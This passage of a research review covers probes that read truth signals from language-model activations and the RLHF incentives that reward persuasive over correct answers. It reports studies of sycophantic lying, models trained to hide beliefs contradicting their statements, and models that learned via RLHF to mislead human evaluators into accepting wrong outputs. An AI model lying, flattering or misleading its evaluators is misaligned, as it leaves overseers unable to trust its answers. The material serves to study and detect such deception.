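Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations for the version answered "Yes" and for the version answered "No". It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then fits a logistic probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimizes the average over all questions of

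L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final probability for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer from the model's output and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tested a sixth model but left it out of the averages because it had trained on most of the questions. Most of the sets were about the content of a given text, such as whether a review was positive, rather than facts about the world.

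Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's output from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The model behaved similarly when the questions in the prompt had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating wrong answers while representing the right ones internally.

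The loss doesn't show which end of the direction means "true", and the published accuracies use whichever choice scored better. Other properties that flip between "yes" and "no" can also produce a low loss. For example, a marker of what most articles say might give "Colbert invented the word" 0.95 and its negation 0.05, for a loss of 0.0025, which is the same loss as a marker of the truth that gives 0.05 and 0.95. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that after the method removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

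Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labeled sentences and a small neural network instead of a linear probe. On topics the network hadn't seen, it averaged 71% accuracy with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%. The network's scores also differed from text probability. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but the network scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62.

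A model can write a sentence that its activations indicate is false, because it commits to one token at a time. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that places the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of". No correct ending is possible after those words, since Morocco isn't a republic, and the model completed the sentence with "Niger".

The probe did much worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was at most 64%, and it labelled about 70% of them true when only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it might be labelling any plausible sentence as true. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 brought accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, a far stronger model, labelled 84% of the same sentences correctly when they asked it directly. Servedio et al. (2025) later argued that much of the research on truth inside models relies on artificial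 statements like those in the training set, which limits how well its results apply to text that models write.

Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements to test whether one direction could separate true from false across very different kinds of statement. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean. Training on statements together with their opposites ("smaller" as well as "larger") made probes transfer better.

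The data also included sets of statements in which probable text was often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across such negated city statements, truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.63. A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some of these sets, so the truth probes were detecting something other than text probability.

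Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for true statements. In Llama 2 13B, a difference-of-means direction fitted to city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on Spanish translations, and a logistic direction scored 0.33. But a difference-of-means direction fitted only to probable and improbable text scored 0.70. Truth and text probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, which may explain the 0.70 score and makes the experiment weaker evidence that the model uses truth in particular.

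Since every statement was uncontroversial, the probes could equally have been detecting what people commonly believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

### True, false and neither

The probes in all three studies sort statements into true and false. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that such probes rest on three mistaken assumptions:

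- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** If so, less support for a statement always means more support for its negation. A model that has never encountered a town has no support for either, and a two-way probe has nowhere to put that case.
- **Human labels match what the model has learned.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau has no reason to represent it as false. A probe trained on the label may learn what the labeller knows instead. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model may be uncertain or the probe may be poor.
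- **The signal is at the last token.** "Boston is in the US." becomes true at "US", and the model need not carry the signal over to the full stop.

The sAwMIL probe uses the activations of every token in a statement. To learn the "true" signal, it first selects the tokens that best distinguish true statements from the rest, keeping only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then fits an ordinary linear classifier to those tokens. It does the same for "false" and "neither" and combines the three scores into probabilities.

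Conformal prediction can then compare the probe's scores with those of labelled statements held back for the purpose. It returns a set of labels that should contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result is uncertain. The guarantee applies only to statements like the ones held back. The right label is still the one humans assigned, so the method still partly depends on the second assumption.

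The test used about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names and checked that they referred to nothing real, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They compared six methods on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters each. One method was to ask the model a multiple-choice question. Three were two-way probes, including the difference of means. These three probes could abstain, which counted as "neither". The other two methods were three-way probes, one of them sAwMIL.

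The two-way probes did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and worse on other topics. They often classified statements about invented places as true or false with high confidence, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. When asked, though, models tended to overuse one answer; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, answered "false" too often. Both three-way probes did substantially better on their training topic, and sAwMIL transferred best to new topics.

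Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. If the two were exact opposites, the cosine similarity between sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions would be −1, but it was clearly higher. The effective rank of the pair was 1.93, on a scale where directions along a single line score near 1 and two perpendicular directions score 2.

The third class could produce some of this asymmetry by itself. Suppose true statements have activations (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and statements about invented places (0, 0). The first number marks truth and the second marks familiar names, so true and false are perfect mirror images. Yet the direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, 0.5), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is

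(−2.25 + 0.25) / (2.25 + 0.25) = −0.8.

So the result is good evidence that one line can't represent all three classes, but weaker evidence that a model stores truth and falsehood in different ways. The "neither" signal might similarly reflect unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need checking against natural examples of things a model doesn't know.

They also shifted activations along each "true" direction just before the word that completes a claim, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than of a random word. The normalized effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference of means more effective than the alternatives, but they compared it with different probes and had the model classify completed statements as true or false.

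Whatever the "neither" output detects, a builder can use it to flag claims about which the model has no information. It would not flag the claim about Colbert, because the model has plenty of information relevant to it.

### Whether activations add anything to the output

Probes require access to the model and a set of labelled statements, so they are worth building only if activations contain information about correctness that the output lacks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with the output of five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

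A difference-of-means probe, fitted to the right and wrong answers to 50 questions, can be used to choose among the possible answers to new ones. On science questions, this was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest length-averaged text probability. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy, for example, rose from 44% to 66.5%.

These gains don't establish that activations contain more information than the output does. They may be due at least as much to the baseline, length-averaged text probability, which is a poor way to read the output because of the problems with wording and length described earlier. Listing the options with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities would avoid those problems, but the comparison didn't include that method.

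The largest gains, 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, with a probe fitted to 50 of its own questions. A probe fitted to science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in the three models tested. The TruthfulQA probe may have learned something that separates that test's right answers from its wrong ones, such as whether an answer contradicts the question. The science probe didn't help with answers that a model wrote freely. When the probe picked one of five answers to each trivia question, 35.3% of its picks were right, compared with 36.0% without the probe.

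Other recent comparisons mostly find a small gain:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The output could not supply the rest, and how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used the output. On multiple-choice questions the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database it rose by 0.004 or less, partly because the detector was already close to perfect.
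- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based only on features of the question, such as its category. The probe was 2.4 points more accurate overall and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions, both within the noise.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests a reason for the small gain. A model must compute whether to refuse a question, so its activations have to encode that decision. But the model may not represent whether its answer is true, since that depends on the world as well as the answer.

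The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which fitted linear models to activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. These estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language models wrote, especially for less common statistics, and the pattern held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A model may represent roughly how rich a region is without being able to write the exact figure, whereas a true-or-false verdict takes only one word.

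Builders can run the same comparison on their own claims. They fit one predictor to the best output scores available, including the probabilities of lettered options, and a second to those scores plus the probe's. They then compare the two on topics left out of the fitting. If the second does no better, the output alone is enough for those claims.

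## Testing whether the signal follows truth or something that usually goes with it

A probe can separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly without detecting truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also probable text, links two names that often appear together, is believed by nearly everyone, and is what a listener would expect to hear. "The city of Paris is in Japan" has none of these properties. On statements like these, a probe that had learned any one of them would score the same as a probe that had learned truth.

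To find out whether a probe has learned truth or a property that usually goes with it, a builder needs statements that have one but not the other. The table gives one such comparison for each of four such properties.

| Rival | True statements | False statements | AUROC if the probe follows truth | AUROC if it follows the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | "The city of Paris is not in Japan." (improbable wording) | "The city of Paris is not in France." (more probable wording) | 1 | 0 |
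| Sentence form | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'nose'." | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Common belief | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year." | "Stephen Colbert invented the word 'truthiness'." | 1 | 0 |
| Listener's expectation | A true statement after a request for false ones | A false statement after the same request | 1 | 0 |

Sentence form has two entries because it can mislead a probe in two ways. A probe fitted to affirmative sentences may have learned to detect whether two terms belong together, and would then score true sentences containing "not" as false and false ones as true. A probe may also have learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood, and would then give all negated sentences similar scores.

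An AUROC near 0 is strong evidence for a rival explanation, since a probe can't rank nearly every pair backwards unless it is detecting something. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the probe may be following something unrelated to the comparison, or the model may not have worked out the answer.

### Crossing truth with text probability

A crossed test set contains all four combinations of truth and a rival. Suppose a builder has three sets, each with 100 true and 100 false statements, that mix probable and improbable wording in different proportions. If a share t of the true statements and a share f of the false ones have probable wording, a probe that follows only text probability gets

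AUROC = 0.5 + (t − f)/2,

counting each tie as half. A third kind of probe gives a statement one point for being true and one for having probable wording.

| Test set | True, probable | True, improbable | False, probable | False, improbable | AUROC: truth | AUROC: text probability | AUROC: both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
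| Reversed | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.595 |

On ordinary statements, the mixed probe is almost indistinguishable from one that follows truth alone. On the reversed set, its AUROC is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90/2) = 0.595. This makes the probe look nearly useless, although it ranks every true statement above every false one with equally probable wording. A builder should therefore also calculate the AUROC separately for the probable and the improbable statements.

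Marks and Tegmark's statements come close to the ordinary and reversed sets. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gives it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. It is −0.63 for the negated cities and −0.89 for the negated translations, so the negated translations are the harder test for a probe that follows text probability.

*The Geometry of Truth* describes a control that leaves truth out. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. One passage comes from a market report on sweaters and another from a programming question, and neither is a factual claim. A probe fitted to these passages can learn text probability but not truth, which explains why it did well on statements about Spanish translations but worse than chance on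 some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. A builder can also run the test in reverse, by checking whether a truth probe separates the likely passages from the unlikely ones. It should score about 0.5, which is chance, and a higher score would suggest that it partly follows text probability.

The control varies only the last token, so it may miss a signal that reflects the probability of a whole sentence. Neither the control nor the negated sentences separate truth from plausibility. For example, people seldom write that Paris is not in Japan, but anyone who took the training data at face value would accept it, so the sentence is plausible as well as true.

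Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they looked for a grammar signal in 25 models. They reasoned that a real grammar signal should carry over from one kind of grammatical error to another, but not to properties such as plausibility or to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. They also fitted "null" probes to shuffled labels and counted a probe as successful only if it beat the null probes by a statistically significant margin of at least 5%. They set that margin after testing probes on the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where no probe should succeed. A truth probe can be checked in the same way by testing it at the word "in" in "The city of Paris is in France", before the model has processed "France".

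### Negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes on the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly but only 40.8% of negated ones. In two earlier layers, accuracy on negated facts was 37.3%. About half of the negated statements were true, so a badly placed threshold alone could have lowered accuracy only to about 50%. The probes must therefore have ranked some false statements above true ones.

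Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 52.6% and 60.1%, depending on the layer.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They approximate a statement's activations as

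a = μ + τG + τpP,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

In this model, a difference-of-means probe fitted only to affirmative statements finds the direction G + P. A true negated statement differs from its topic's average by G − P, so its score is

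(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

The probe works on negated statements if G is longer than P, gets true and false backwards if P is longer, and does no better than chance if they are equally long. Fitting the probe to both affirmative and negated statements lets the builder separate G from P.

Bürger and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. The general direction separated true from false in both affirmative and negated statements on topics left out of training. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". The same two directions appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Their classifier labelled 94% of simple statements correctly and detected about 95% of lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, though the conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8% over 52 scenarios.

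Poulis and colleagues repeated the measurement at every layer of the similar Llama-3.1-8B and found that the relative shares of P and G vary by layer. At layer 7, P explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and G about 0.10. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers G explained the larger share. If these shares are roughly proportional to |P|² and |G|², a probe fitted to affirmative statements should swap true and false on negated ones in the early layers, fail on them around layer 12 and work later.

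From layer 4 onwards, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. Its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but rose to a high value in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

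Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth, and the evidence from the different layers supports them. But Bürger and colleagues' advice to fit probes to both negated and affirmative statements still holds. A builder should also test several layers on negated statements, since a score from affirmative statements alone can't distinguish layer 4 from layer 20.

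### Claims that take several steps to check

Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes could detect the truth of simple city statements in early to middle layers, but could do so for arithmetic and counting only in much later layers, probably because the model has to compute the answer first. At layer 12, a probe fitted to sums with one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on other such sums.

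Transfer was poor between tasks that needed different numbers of steps, even at layer 25:

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one operation | City facts, their negations and pairs joined by "and" | 0.96 (average) |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | New examples of the same task | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic with two operations | Arithmetic with three operations | below 0.65 |

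With two cities, the model doesn't need to count, since it can check whether both are in the named country. The 0.82 shows that a signal for longer lists exists, but the probe for two cities doesn't detect it. Unlike the result for negation, 0.57 is not a reversal, so it doesn't particularly support any of the four rivals. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the drop. The researchers didn't examine the models' answers, so we can't tell how often a model had failed to solve a harder problem.

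Instructions in the prompt also affect a probe's accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes fitted to plain statements became less accurate on factual tasks, and much less accurate at some layers. A builder should therefore use the same prompt when fitting a probe and when applying it, and should probably break a claim that needs several steps into simpler claims.

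### Common misconceptions

A builder can separate truth from common belief by crossing them in the same way. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true and believed, the claim about Colbert is false and believed, the claim about Mercury is true and surprising, and "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" is false and disbelieved. The builder can fit the probe to ordinary facts, then test whether it separates surprising truths from popular myths, such as those in TruthfulQA. A probe that follows common belief will score near 0. These statements also test plausibility, because a popular myth is usually plausible given the training data.

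The form of the statements needs care here as well. Corrections of myths often contain "not" or "contrary to popular belief", so a probe could do well by treating those words as signs of truth. The test should therefore include false corrections. Marks and Tegmark use one from an earlier collection: "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous." (They are.)

A low score can come from the model rather than the probe. If the model has learned the myth, even a probe that perfectly reads what the model accepts would score near 0. The builder can ask the model directly whether the myth is true. If the model consistently rejects the myth but the probe marks it as true, the probe is more likely to be at fault. If the model affirms the myth too, the test can't distinguish a probe that follows common belief from one that accurately reads a mistaken model.

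The prompt can also change what a model appears to accept. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, fitted probes without labels to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as it processed TruthfulQA. The probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take the questions literally and avoid common myths. If the probes had been detecting a fixed assessment of each claim, this instruction should have made no difference. The effect was less systematic in the other models tested.

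### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests the remaining rival, the listener's expectation, along with how well probes transfer between subjects. It proposes that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in a single domain to ones that work in all of them. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth:

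- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong

A probe fitted to any one kind of statement worked well on the others. One fitted to definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But this doesn't establish that the probes follow truth in the sense used in this report. Nobody carried a ring to Mordor, so a probe that marks "Frodo carried the ring to Mordor" as true is following what informed people accept, unless the sentence is read as shorthand for "in the story, Frodo carried the ring". Also, a language model made most of the false statements from true ones, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by changing a number or a name. The word "not"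 is therefore partly a cue to falsehood.

The probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched from A to D to match the expert, the new answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert favored A and the model kept it.

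The model gives the answer that the listener expects in both examples, so a probe that follows the listener's expectation should score 0.5. A probe that follows truth should score close to 1 if the model's first answers were right. Restricting the data to cases where they were right barely changed the results, and the observed score is much closer to 0.5 than to 1. This doesn't prove that the probes follow the listener's expectation, because a probe that detected nothing relevant would also score 0.5.

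The other kind, which the researchers call expectation-inverted lying, used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The listener now expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. With these labels, a probe that follows literal truth should score 0, and one that follows expectation should score 1. The score of 0.55 on these labels becomes 0.45 when the statements are labelled by whether they are true. The instruction to pretend therefore removed nearly all of the probes' ability to separate true statements from false ones, without making them follow the listener's expectation. Probes fitted to the inverted labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones, as one would expect.

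A probe fitted to all the domains together worked well on each. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists and that probes fitted to a single domain fail to find it. But the joint probe had trained on examples from every domain in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of lie, and the researchers warn that it might not. The inverted labels also require it to give high scores to true statements in ordinary contexts and to false ones after the request to pretend, so it detects something closer to honesty than to truth. A builder who wants a truth signal should label the statements made after that request by whether they are true.

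The researchers also compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes fitted to definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Post-training, which also tends to make models more sycophantic, seems to have moved the signal for sycophantic lying away from the other truth signals. The chat models still represented whether an answer was a sycophantic lie, since a probe fitted to sycophancy itself was nearly perfect. Qwen models showed the same drop, but only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

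### Comparing directions

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their directions, but this can be misleading. Most of the variation in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B lies along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* weights the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

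cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Suppose u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), and the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, respectively. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the two probes rank most statements in a similar order.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine to find that instructions made some probes' directions nearly perpendicular, so that finding alone is weak evidence that the probes detect different things. Their transfer results don't depend on the cosine.

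### Whether the model uses the general direction

The researchers then shifted the activations of Llama-8B along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

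One explanation is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, which a probe can use but the model doesn't. A signal can be easy to read and still have no effect on the model's output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple class of networks, in which a later layer can turn two clearly separated groups of activations into the same output.

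But the experiment can't rule out that the model uses some general truth signal. The researchers had fitted the general direction partly to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on the factual questions, so a general direction fitted without sycophancy might have helped. A builder who wants to make answers more truthful by changing activations needs the model to use the signal, though a builder may not need that for monitoring.

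### A probe designed to ignore the answer's surface

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent a probe from learning surface features of an answer, such as its length. A model answers a trivia question, and the researchers add either "True" or "False" after the answer. The probe has to predict whether the added word correctly describes the answer. The four combinations of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False" are equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word is predictive by itself.

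Small neural networks were fitted to TriviaQA questions and tested on two other sets without further training. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The networks outperformed a conventional probe that only predicted whether the answer was correct in five of the six cases. However, the conventional probe read a different token, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement.

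The balancing also leaves room for a shortcut. Suppose 80% of correct answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. A network can predict that the added word is appropriate when a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False". It will be right 80% of the time with length as its only information about truth. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be combining cues in this way. A linear probe can do this only if the model has already combined the cues, and the best linear probes on the original trivia questions scored 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for the networks. The networks score higher either because they use a shortcut or because some of the truth signal isn't linear.

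The method only partly rules out the possibility that the signal follows an answer's wording rather than its truth. It doesn't address the failures described above, since its tests contain no negated statements, sycophantic answers or requests to pretend. The balancing also doesn't separate truth from plausibility. If plausible answers are usually correct, a signal that marks plausible answers would predict the added word almost as well as one that marks true answers. Combining the four-way labels with a crossed test set would still be worthwhile.

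### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search, Burns and colleagues' method of finding truth without labels, relies on the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that this rule can't identify truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let a probe output p⁺ = h for the "yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" version. The loss is

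[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

because h is either 0 or 1. Every such property therefore gets a perfect score. The proof shows only that these probes exist. Which one the method actually finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

Researchers tested probes on film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. When they added the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers note that the probes may instead have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

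In a subtler test, they gave the model examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic but always answered wrongly about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics correctly. Two other unsupervised methods remained accurate, though the model's activations also showed signs of Alice's opinion.

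Adding more rules of logic would probably exclude "Banana" but not Alice's beliefs, which can be as coherent as true ones. Representing what different people believe should also help a model predict human text.

### True, or what a person would judge true

Labels solve the problem of Alice but raise a harder one, because people supply them. Suppose experts label 1,000 statements and get 20 wrong. A probe that follows truth agrees with 980 of the labels, while one that follows the experts' judgment agrees with all 1,000, so training favors the second. If the experts make no mistakes, both probes agree with every label, so the labels can't distinguish them.

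A crossed test set can't fully solve this either. It would need true statements that the best available judges would call false, and anyone able to label those correctly would be a better judge. A builder can show that a probe doesn't follow public opinion about Colbert, because someone has checked the dictionaries, but nobody can show in the same way that it doesn't follow the views of the best-informed people. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check the report. The problem matters most when a system has information that people don't.

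Truth may be easier to find in the activations than a detailed model of human judgment, especially for claims about physics or code, where the facts help to predict many kinds of text. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people too, because those beliefs help to predict text as well. A probe may find different signals for different subjects.

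Another test uses non-experts as stand-ins for experts who might be wrong. A builder can fit a probe to non-experts' labels, using only claims they find easy, and then test it on claims that they get wrong but experts have settled. If the probe's outputs match the experts' answers, it isn't just copying the people who labelled its data. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe would also be right where the experts are wrong.

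Later outcomes can test more directly whether a signal follows truth or something that usually goes with it. If a model estimates today whether a reaction will produce a certain compound, and a laboratory runs the reaction next month, the label comes from the experiment rather than from what anyone believed beforehand. People still have to read the instruments, so this test doesn't help if the instruments are wrong or someone has tampered with them. It also can't be used for claims that no future observation will settle.

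Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, which is a further difficulty for builders who want to know what a model believes rather than what is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) approaches this by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verifying those beliefs from their written reasoning. Two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities detected lies that models told on instruction, and improved as the models became more capable, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the models' reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because the verification favored beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

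## Training a model to say what it judges true and not what pleases

A model can have an accurate truth signal and still give false answers, because post-training may reward it for something other than accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers, and a second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

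Training a model on human ratings rewards truth if raters can check every answer. Otherwise, it partly rewards truthiness, since raters have to go by how an answer sounds. It can also reward plausibility, because a rater who has often read that Colbert invented "truthiness" will probably approve of an answer that repeats the claim.

### How much weight approval can carry

Suppose a model can give either of two answers. Answer A has a credence of 0.9, but it is hedged and dull, and only 60% of raters would approve of it. Answer B has a credence of 0.5, but it is confident and well written, and 90% would approve. Let approval make up a share w of the reward and correctness the rest. If the credences are calibrated, the expected rewards are

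A: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w

B: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

B gets the higher reward when 0.7w is more than 0.4, which means when approval carries more than about 57% of the reward.

Better checking changes the approval rates themselves. Suppose raters check a share v of answers, approve a checked answer only if it is correct, and judge the rest by how they sound. If B sounds right to everyone and A to 52.5% of raters, the approval rates are

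A: 0.9v + 0.525(1 − v)

B: 0.5v + (1 − v)

When raters check 20% of answers, the approval rates are the 60% and 90% above. When they check more than about 54%, A gets more approval than B, so even a reward based only on approval favors the more accurate answer.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's answers are hard to check. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

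For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

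They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge 250 items from each task, before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program, with higher pay for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
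|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

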